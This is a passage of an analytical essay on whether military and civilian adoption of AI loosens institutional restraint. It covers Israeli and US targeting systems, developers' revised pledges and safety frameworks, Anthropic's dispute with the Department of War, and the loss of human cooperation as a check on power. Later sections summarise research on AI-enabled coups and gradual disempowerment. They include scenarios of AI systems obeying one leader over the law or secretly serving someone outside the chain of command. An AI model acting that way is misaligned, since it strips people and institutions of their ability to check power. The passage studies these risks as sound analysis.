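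Abraham's source, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), spent about "20 seconds" on each target and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". The Post's sources said that vetting took between three minutes and five hours. These sources may be describing different units or weeks, so neither figure is a reliable average. The army says that an officer must approve every recommendation, which is compatible with all these accounts because a 20-second check would meet that requirement.

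The army also accepted more civilian deaths. Tal Mimran, a former army legal adviser, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, said that in the Gaza war the ratio was about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The New York Times reported 20. The army says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict.

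### Did AI loosen Israel's rules?

The Israeli army had AI targeting tools about three years before it loosened its rules on strikes. It developed Lavender in 2020 and used an AI-assisted list of targets in its short war with Hamas in 2021. Fortune (2024) reports that until October 2023 the army still reserved such assassinations for senior operatives whom it had assessed thoroughly. The New York Times found that the order raising the limit to 20 civilians went out within hours of Hamas's attack. Having the tools was therefore not enough to loosen the rules, which commanders changed deliberately after the deadliest attack in Israel's history.

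But the tools made the new rules far more consequential. The army could make little use of permission to bomb junior militants in their homes unless it could find them. Lavender supplied names, and another system reportedly alerted the army when a targeted man came home, often to his family. The Post also reports that the list of targets prepared before the war ran low, and that Gospel added hundreds more so the bombing could continue without a pause.

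Without AI, Israel would almost certainly still have bombed Gaza heavily. It might have run out of specific targets and slowed down, which would have saved lives. It might also have started bombing whole districts, as American airmen did in Japan after precision bombing had disappointing results, and that could have killed even more people. The public evidence cannot show which was more likely.

Bode and Huelss's mechanism fits the way soldiers estimated civilian harm better than it fits the order of October 2023. In one campaign against about 50 buildings, analysts estimated how many residents remained in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower. If the estimate was a quarter of the usual population or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery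 was dead. A soldier in the unit was stunned by how crude this was, and said that without AI the army might have called residents, which would have been slower but more accurate. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also asks whether cell tower data is accurate enough for military decisions. Because analysts had a formula to apply, a rough count became good enough without anyone needing to announce it.

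According to The New York Times, the army began tightening some of its rules in November 2023 and halved the number of civilians it would endanger to kill a low-ranking militant. The rules remained much looser than before the war. The army made this partial correction while it still had the tools, but after many of the deaths.

### What happened to Unit 8200

Israel's largest intelligence unit, Unit 8200, began to change well before October 2023. Its signals intelligence work had long depended on analysts who knew Arabic and on a "culture of warning", in which even a junior analyst could bypass superiors to alert senior commanders.

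Yossi Sariel took command of the unit in February 2021. In a book written under a pen name, he had argued that AI could replace 80% of intelligence analysts specialising in foreign languages within five years and would remove a "human bottleneck" in wartime. Former officers told the Post that under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists, disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining, and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60% of its staff had engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier.

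Reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or from software, and one former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language software misunderstood important slang. For example, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell when they meant the fruit.

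In this case the technology, or at least enthusiasm for it, clearly preceded the change in the institution. It changed who belonged to the unit and what they practised, both of which supported the unit's values. In Selznick's terms, the unit no longer treated its tool as expendable, because it would rather lose officers than slow the tool's adoption.

Two former senior leaders believe that the change helped Hamas surprise Israel. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The two former leaders may have their own reasons to blame Sariel, who declined to comment. Intelligence services also missed surprise attacks long before AI, and Israel's leaders believed that Hamas did not want a war, which could have led them to dismiss a good warning from any source.

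Losing a culture of warning is different from losing restraint, but the two are probably connected, because a junior analyst who can tell a general that an attack is coming can also say that a target looks wrong. This is only a plausible inference, since none of the Post's sources describes such a case.

### The United States: Maven and the 2026 strategy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Wood and colleagues call this kind of task intelligence processing, and distinguish it from nominating targets, where software may take over much of the judgement about whom to attack. Maven moved from processing intelligence to nominating targets. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir helped build, combines many sources of data and lets staff turn a detection into a proposed target. Emelia Probasco reported in 2024 that about 20 people at one army headquarters used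 it to do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the department's AI strategy at SpaceX in January 2026. The strategy calls for rapid adoption throughout the department and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that AI now shapes which options reach a commander, and that competition with rival states can reduce "institutional tolerance for deep evaluation". They want doctrine to specify where AI may inform or speed up a decision. They argue from incentives and do not present a case in which an American commander gave up judgement.

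The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was the first large test. The Wall Street Journal and other newspapers, citing unnamed people, reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude with Maven to help identify and rank targets. The department was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time over how it could use the model. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used AI tools to sort through data quickly, and said that people always made the final decision about what to shoot.

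On the first day a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed many children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry blamed American forces and outdated information about the site. Armies made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had used old maps and misplaced its intended target. AI could make such errors more common if it left less time to check each site, or rarer if it compared old records with recent images.

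The rules on civilian harm and the technology changed at different times. In 2022, when Maven was already five years old, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian casualties, with new staff and a centre to study them. He did so after the mistaken strike on Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul. In 2025 Hegseth reversed direction: he dismissed senior military lawyers, moved to close the offices Austin had created, and told generals that the country would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

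Hegseth had held this view for years. In a 2024 book he described telling his platoon in Iraq to ignore a military lawyer's advice about when they could shoot. The looser standard therefore came from a political appointment and from resentments from an earlier war. He would probably have made the same changes even if Maven had never existed. The strikes on suspected drug boats did not require AI either.

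AI may still affect how long the looser standard lasts. The offices Hegseth moved to close would have measured whether faster targeting was killing more civilians. If commanders learn their work without such measurements, a later secretary who wants to restore the old standard will have less evidence that anything went wrong.

### Ukraine: points for confirmed hits

Ukraine rewards drone units with points for the damage they do. A unit uploads video of a strike, officials check it, and the unit can spend its points on drones and other equipment in an online market. In early 2025, a tank was worth 40 points and a dead Russian soldier was worth six. The government can change the point values whenever it wants units to concentrate on something else.

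The point values seem to affect which targets units pursue. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who introduced the scheme, told Politico in 2025 that the government had raised the reward for killing a soldier from two points to six, and that the number killed had doubled within a month. He was promoting his own scheme, and the fighting varied from month to month. But a unit that needs drones to survive has an obvious reason to choose targets that earn them.

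The scheme resembles the American body count in Vietnam and the tallies that some Australian soldiers kept in Afghanistan, but officials outside the unit check the video, which makes it harder to invent a kill or to count a dead farmer as a fighter. Another difference is that most of the targets are uniformed soldiers of an invading army on a front line. But video is less useful for showing whether a wounded man was trying to surrender, particularly if the recording starts late.

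The points can also encourage restraint. The government offered about ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one, because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange. If drone crews began guiding surrendering soldiers to safety for the points, the scheme would protect lives without making anyone more merciful, and that protection would depend on how many points a capture earned.

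The points scheme is not an AI system, but Ukraine does use AI for other tasks, such as recognising targets in video and guiding a drone through the last seconds of its flight when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports that some Ukrainian drones attack without human approval in this final stage. Wood and colleagues consider such limited autonomy less troubling than software that recommends whom to kill, because an operator has usually already set the mission and its limits. They see unreliability as the main danger of this kind of autonomy.

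Standards have loosened in Ukraine as well. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), by a reporter who spent time with Ukrainian drone units, says that Ukraine changed its drone training to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats after Russian soldiers attacked in civilian clothes and vehicles. One Ukrainian soldier thought his side should respond in kind, but he had also seen AI guidance lock onto vehicles regardless of whether they were civilian. Other soldiers wanted limits, including a drone commander who said AI should only guide munitions to coordinates people had already chosen.

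In this case, the enemy's conduct and the danger of losing the war explain most of the change. Ukrainian crews would probably have become more willing to shoot at a car they were unsure about even with manually steered drones. AI makes a mistaken choice harder to correct, because a pilot who has lost the link cannot turn the drone away if a child gets out of the car.

### Can AI make armies more restrained?

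The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could behave better in war than human soldiers do. According to Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), which disputes his argument, Arkin holds that a machine would not seek revenge, get angry or be afraid, and that engineers could program it never to break the laws of war. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that human soldiers commit war crimes with frightening frequency, so the relevant question is whether a machine would do better, a comparison that many critics avoid.

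The argument is persuasive about some crimes, such as those of the Australian soldiers who murdered prisoners to prove themselves to their comrades. Targeting software has no such motive. Some of the Israeli testimony also supports Arkin. London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* quotes a soldier who said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and added, "The machine did it coldly." He was speaking after an attack in which many soldiers had lost friends, and he may well have been right that a grieving analyst would choose targets badly.

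But the decision to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant was a policy. Software applies such a policy more consistently than frightened soldiers would, and without the hesitation a soldier might feel when the target's family is at home. Arkin's argument works best for an army whose soldiers break good rules. Following the rules more closely offers civilians little protection when the rules themselves are the problem.

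Better identification has a similar limit. An army that knows exactly where a commander is can wait until he is alone or strike at once, and the technology does not determine which it does. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* relays a New York Times report that AI helped Israel find and kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in October 2023. The intelligence was correct, but the strike also killed more than 125 civilians, according to Airwars, a group that tracks such deaths.

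The Israeli army says that its AI tools have "minimised collateral damage". This could be true of individual strikes even if the campaign killed far more people, because the tools also increased the number of strikes. Researchers could test the claim by comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without AI, for similar targets and under the same limit on how many civilian deaths the army would accept. Israel has not published the figures needed for this comparison.

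AI could help most with record-keeping, and armies already have much of what they need. A targeting system can store who approved a strike, how long they looked, what evidence they opened and how many civilians they expected to kill. An inspector could use these records to find an officer who approved 200 targets in an hour, rather than relying on a soldier to tell a journalist. Ukraine's video checks show that an army can review a great many strikes when it has a reason to. Its officials check the footage for hits, but they could also use it to look for people who had raised their hands to surrender.

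## AI developers and civilian organisations: whether adoption changes values outside the military

In Israel, Ukraine and the United States, a war or a new defence secretary could explain most of the loosening even if AI had no effect. Civilian organisations have no enemy to fear or take revenge on. If their values also change after they adopt AI, the cause must be something else. It could be AI itself, but it could also be money, competition or government pressure.

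AI developers are the easiest organisations to track, because they publish limits on their own conduct and outsiders keep the old versions. These limits are professed values, and a company can rewrite one without changing its actual values, either because it found the old rule badly written or because it is giving way to pressure it dislikes. It would be a sign of deeper change if the company left the limit off after the pressure ended, stopped giving up money for the limit's original purpose, or began to punish employees who still cared about that purpose.

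### Google's pledge against weapons

In 2017 Google began work on Maven, now a Pentagon targeting system. Several thousand employees signed a letter in 2018 objecting to "the business of war", and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles listing applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

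Google removed the list in February 2025. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which do not rule out weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

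They did not argue that AI weapons had turned out less harmful than Google thought in 2018, so better information about the technology explains little of the change. Better information about the world may explain more, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine persuaded many people in the industry that democracies needed better weapons. Revenue is another possible reason, because in 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

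Google's managers may also never have held the value they professed. The pledge followed a revolt by engineers whom the company could not easily replace, and it may have been a concession to them. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company said they had disrupted their colleagues' work, and a sit-in is more disruptive than a signed letter. Still, the dismissals are better evidence of the values Google acted on than the wording of its principles, because they show what the company would tolerate. They suggest that employees had lost influence over military work before Google removed the pledge.

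### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then replaced it with a policy that prohibited users from harming themselves or others, including by developing or using weapons, but no longer banned military use in general. OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to secure open-source software.

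The new wording could be a sensible correction, since the old wording prohibited an army from using ChatGPT even to translate a medical leaflet. But anyone could tell when a user had broken the old rule, which is the advantage Thomas Schelling saw in "no gas". It is easier to dispute whether a use breaks a rule of "no harm". In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to help the arms company Anduril improve its defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Shooting down a drone protects people, so OpenAI could reasonably say that it had kept its principle. The American bomber crews of 1943 could also have defended each step as their targets widened from a factory to the rail yard beside it.

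The wording alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI was correcting a clumsy rule or wanted military customers. A record of the military contracts it has turned down since 2024, and their value, would be much more informative.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which specify what they will do if a model develops dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it adopted a new framework that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This framework dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would help nobody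 if rivals carried on. The new framework also added regular public reports on risk.

OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Its December 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. An April 2025 revision let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announced the change and stayed more protective than that developer.

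These revisions make restraint depend on rivals, as Roosevelt's 1939 appeal against bombing cities did. The companies cite competition as their reason, so it is hardly an alternative explanation. The question is whether they still want what the old promise was meant to achieve. A company that regretted the change would press for rules binding everyone and restore its promise once such rules existed, whereas one that had come to value being first for its own sake would find a new reason to keep going.

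The companies revised their frameworks partly because they had learned more. In 2023 they expected tests to show fairly clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, but such tests have proved hard to interpret. Not all the changes loosened the frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, but five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list.

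### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, and allowed them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could neither see how the Department of War used Claude nor stop a particular use.

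In the autumn of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the Department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

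There is a democratic argument for the Department's position, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by the local news site WFMD said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how the military uses AI than about the uses themselves.

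Officials also said they feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a mission abroad. Media reports identified the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to that use of Claude. The California court found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered.

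The courts have ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and set aside one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold another, under a broader 2018 law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the Secretary of War must "determine how best to balance the competing risks". Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

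Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence about its values than any published principle, because Hegseth had already told the company the consequences of refusing. It later presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A company that did not care about its limits would probably have signed. But refusing also had advantages. A company that attracts staff and customers by promising safety has commercial reasons to be seen keeping its word, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity. Anthropic had also given up most of its other restrictions in the same negotiation, and in the same month it dropped its promise to pause training.

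Amodei's reasons for Anthropic's limits make it possible to tell whether dropping one later would reflect a change in values. The limit on autonomous weapons is based on Claude's reliability, so Anthropic could lift it for a more reliable model and still hold the same values. If Anthropic permitted mass surveillance while the law remained as it is, that would be harder to explain without a change in values.

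The dispute may have changed the limits on military AI even if it changed nobody's values. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Michael estimated in September that about 90% of the Department's classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He argued that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

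OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so their employers' policies did not represent everyone who worked there. If a government keeps only the suppliers that accept its terms, the remaining companies will be those that set fewer limits. Darius Rejali described a similar effect when decent professionals leave an organisation that tortures.

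### Charities that turned AI down

AI developers are an unusual case because they sell the technology that might be changing them. In *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that use AI but don't sell it. Between March and May 2025 they interviewed 15 people who ran or advised on AI projects, 11 of them in environmental organisations, three in humanitarian ones and one in development. Each interview lasted about an hour.

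Some organisations decided whether to use AI at all on the basis of their values. A digital director at an environmental charity would not use it for recruitment or personal data because of the risks of bias and loss of privacy. A head of data rejected ChatGPT because it was not open source, and would not use AI-supported decisions that nobody could explain. Others accepted AI on conditions, such as keeping data on their organisation's own systems. Humanitarian staff were especially cautious, and one feared that a system would miss vulnerable people. The organisations mostly used AI for drafting, summarising and analysing data, and kept people in charge of decisions with serious consequences.

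This reverses the pattern that premise 3 predicts, because the values came first and determined what the organisation adopted. But many of these organisations could not have adopted much more even if they had wanted to. Ten of the 15 interviewees described their data as a liability as well as an asset, often because it sat in incompatible systems that earlier projects had built to satisfy donors. The organisations also struggled to hire engineers, and promising pilots stalled while waiting for approval. Their limited adoption therefore does not yet show that they would refuse to automate decisions if they had the means.

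Staff used ChatGPT every day, whether or not their organisation had a plan for it. The director who excluded AI from recruitment also encouraged colleagues to use it for other work, because it saved time and improved quality. Any change in these organisations' values may come through such routine use, which an ethics review of large projects would not catch.

The interviewees were mostly senior people at large international charities, who have some reason to describe their employers as principled. The researchers found them through a network of organisations they already worked with, and two of the researchers work for the conservation charity WWF. A better test would be to check in five years, when the data are in order and the tools are cheaper, whether the exclusions are still in place.

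### Designers who began to count differently

Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026), in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, studied people whose employers had already embraced AI. They held five online workshops between May and July 2025 with 15 user-experience designers and researchers, who work out how people will use a website or an app. The participants, from the United States, Canada and South Korea, worked through invented situations, such as an order from management to use AI. Fourteen of them then gave individual interviews about their own workplaces.

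Most had taken up AI to save time, and one said it made him ten times better, but they found the benefit hard to measure. Their teams often counted how many people had signed up for a tool or downloaded it, which measures use rather than improvement in the work. They usually didn't count the hours spent rewriting prompts and correcting mistakes. This is an early form of goal displacement, because teams start to treat using AI as an achievement regardless of what it produces.

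The teams also rewarded some people and discouraged others. Colleagues admired a designer who tried out tools on his own initiative. A manager said of staff who objected to AI on ethical grounds that "we literally have to push them to use it". One product designer who had automated much of his work feared losing his core skills and his value to the company. An intern worried about abilities that people would no longer use.

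A senior designer said her team used to have productive conflicts over a design, but had begun to accept the AI's answer because it seemed "less political". This change matters more for an institution's values than the hours saved, because colleagues who disagree can correct one another, as Schmitz and Bryson argued of civil servants. A team that stops arguing about layouts may lose the habit of arguing about whether to build the product.

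Nobody measured these teams before they adopted AI, so the study relies on people's memories, and people often remember the past as more thoughtful than it was. Some of the firms had presumably valued speed all along. Cha and colleagues say that adoption reflects an organisation's culture. Start-ups experimented freely, while firms in healthcare and finance moved slowly because of privacy rules and clients' demands. So even among the designers, a firm's habits determined how it took up AI, and AI then affected what the firm counted and whom it praised.

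The contrast between the charities and the designers may also come from whom the researchers interviewed. Most of the charity interviewees had some say over which tools their organisations adopted, and they described values as limits on AI, whereas most of the designers had little say and described pressure to use AI. Junior staff at a charity might report similar pressure, and executives at a design firm might talk about their principles.

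## When power no longer depends on many people's cooperation

Google gave up Maven after protests from engineers it could not easily replace. Most institutions also depend on their members, who can refuse an order, leak it, resign or work slowly. A leader who expects such resistance may never give the order. An institution can therefore behave better than its leaders would like.

If machines did the work, leaders could manage without the consent of the people who do it now. Conduct might get worse at once because nobody would be there to obstruct leaders. The institution's operative values could also change, but more slowly, since what it tolerates depends partly on what its members will accept.

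### Losing influence gradually or all at once

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, partly because people steer them openly, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this dependence does more for citizens than elections do, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

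On their account, citizens pay taxes, so a government has a reason to care whether they prosper. Citizens also staff the army and the police, so a government has to avoid antagonising the families it recruits from, and police officers can refuse to fire. Officials and judges can use their discretion to soften a harsh rule. AI could take over this work and generate most of the tax revenue, and elections could then continue while mattering less and less. Nobody has to intend this. Each ministry or company automates because its rivals do, or because machines are cheaper and do not take bribes or build up a following of their own.

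Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence markets, voters and governments have on one another can do harm as well as correct problems. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway both governments and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone by taxing AI companies, people would have an income, but they would rely on the state for it even though the state no longer depended on them.

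The nearest real example is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from oil or similar sources and so needs little tax from its citizens. Political scientists disagree about how much this weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data going back to the nineteenth century, found that oil did not generally make countries less democratic. Michael Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appears from the 1970s onwards, when governments took control of the revenue from foreign companies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. But Norway still needs its citizens to teach, nurse, police and fight, so it cannot show what happens when a state needs neither their taxes nor their work.

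*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes a faster and more deliberate route. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, but sufficiently capable AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could replace them all.

Leaders might obtain such a workforce through ordinary decisions. In one hypothetical scenario, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and their makers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority. In another, a popular president fills the government with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but this has little effect because he is already replacing officials. In a third, engineers at an AI company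 ask for ethical limits beyond what the law requires, and managers refuse because the limits would slow the work.

Forethought also warns of AI systems that secretly serve someone outside the chain of command, and of a few people having sole access to superhuman hacking or weapons design. Both are ways to capture an institution, but an AI workforce that openly obeys the institution's leaders could change its values even if nobody has captured it.

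The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Armies still need soldiers for most of what they do, so the need for people's cooperation will probably stop restraining institutions that rely on office work before it stops restraining armies.

### Fifty people or three

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 50 people, each of whom has an independent 2% chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so at least one person refuses about 64% of the time. If machines do most of the work and the order needs only three people, the chance that everyone complies rises to about 94%, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

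Assuming independence is unrealistic, because members of an institution share training and commanders and spend time together. Suppose instead that in nine units out of ten nobody would ever refuse, while in the tenth each person refuses with a probability of 20%. The average probability of refusal is still 2%, but the order now passes unopposed about 90% of the time, because everyone willing to refuse is in one unit out of ten. If everyone copies the first person, 50 people offer no more protection than one, and the order passes 98% of the time. A patrol in which objectors face ostracism, like some Australian patrols in Afghanistan, is probably closer to this than to independence.

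A single refusal may also achieve nothing. If the commander can find substitutes for up to two people, the order fails only when at least three of the 50 refuse. Even if each person decides independently, the order would then be carried out about 92% of the time. Refusal works much better when one person's example moves others, or when news of it reaches someone who can intervene. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and Congress began to consider impeaching him.

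In his obedience experiments of the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram measured how other people's example affects obedience. An experimenter told participants to give what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to another person, who was an actor and received none. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused partway through, only 4 of 40 continued to the end. When someone else gave the shocks and the participant only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 did.

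Involving more people can therefore strengthen restraint, because some may object, or weaken it, because each may feel responsible for only a small share of the harm. Reducing the number removes possible objectors but could give those who remain a clearer sense of responsibility. That is less likely if they only approve what a machine proposes, because their position then resembles that of Milgram's assistants.

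### When soldiers refused and when they didn't

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, held out in the parliament building, surrounded by a large crowd. The plotters planned to have the KGB's Alpha Group storm the building on the night of 20 August, but its officers refused. Several army commanders also hesitated, and the coup collapsed the next day. Much of this story comes from the officers' later accounts, and once Yeltsin had won they had good reason to stress their own courage. Two years later Yeltsin was himself in conflict with the parliament and ordered the army to shell the same building. The army did so after his defence minister asked for the order in writing.

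In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. On the night of 3 June the 38th Army killed many people on its way to Tiananmen Square. Even a general's refusal did not stop the operation, because other officers took his place and the troops obeyed them.

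Fear of punishment cannot explain why a German reserve police battalion massacred Jews in the Polish town of Józefów in July 1942. Historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how Major Wilhelm Trapp told the battalion of nearly 500 men that they had to shoot the town's Jewish women, children and old people, but offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and Trapp did not punish them. The others murdered about 1,500 people, although more men dropped out once the shooting had begun. Browning thinks many stayed because they did not want to leave an ugly task to their comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, puts much more weight on hatred of Jews.

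Needing many people's cooperation therefore makes refusal possible but does not make it likely. Soldiers refused in Moscow when the outcome was uncertain, a rival leader had a claim to legitimacy, and they could see others wavering. Conscripts in Algeria acted similarly in 1961 after hearing de Gaulle on their transistor radios forbidding them to obey the rebel generals. The argument about AI is strongest for situations like these, where a few refusals can decide which side an army takes. It is weaker for crimes that most of those involved were willing to commit, because replacing those people with machines would have removed little resistance.

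### Does power change its holder?

People would still command an obedient AI workforce, so it matters how power affects those people. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, published by the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues in 2006, contains the best-known experiment on this question. Some of its 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and the rest wrote about a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. Drawing it so that an onlooker can read it suggests that a person has spontaneously considered the onlooker's view. About 33% of the students who recalled having power drew the E as if to read it themselves, compared with 12% of those who recalled being under someone's power.

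The experiment had so few participants that the difference came from a handful of people. Other experiments in the paper had similar results. Students who had recalled having power were worse at taking into account that other people lacked their private knowledge, and worse at reading emotions from faces.

Later attempts to repeat these results have mostly failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the E task in person and with American and British participants online. Only the American online sample leaned in the original direction. The overall odds ratio, where 1 means no difference, was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), so the data are compatible with no effect or a modest one in either direction.

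A much larger project repeated one of the experiments on private knowledge with 2,969 participants, who imagined sending a colleague a sarcastic message about a restaurant and judged how the colleague would take it. The difference between the groups was 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 in the original experiment. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this attempt as failed.

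Galinsky and others have defended the method. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, argue that the effect of recalling power depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* points out that researchers do not control how people recall the event, which could affect the results. Either point might explain a failed replication. But if the effect depends on how a person remembers a past event, the method provides little evidence about how power affects a minister who holds it every day.

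Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave people real power over money in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much everyone receives and the others have to accept it. Leaders could increase their own earnings by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. In the first study, of 478 people, they did so more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. The second study, of 240 people, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

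This is better evidence than the forehead experiment, because the leaders actually held power and took other people's money. However, leaders with more options also had more opportunities to take money, so some may only have been doing what they would always have done given the chance.

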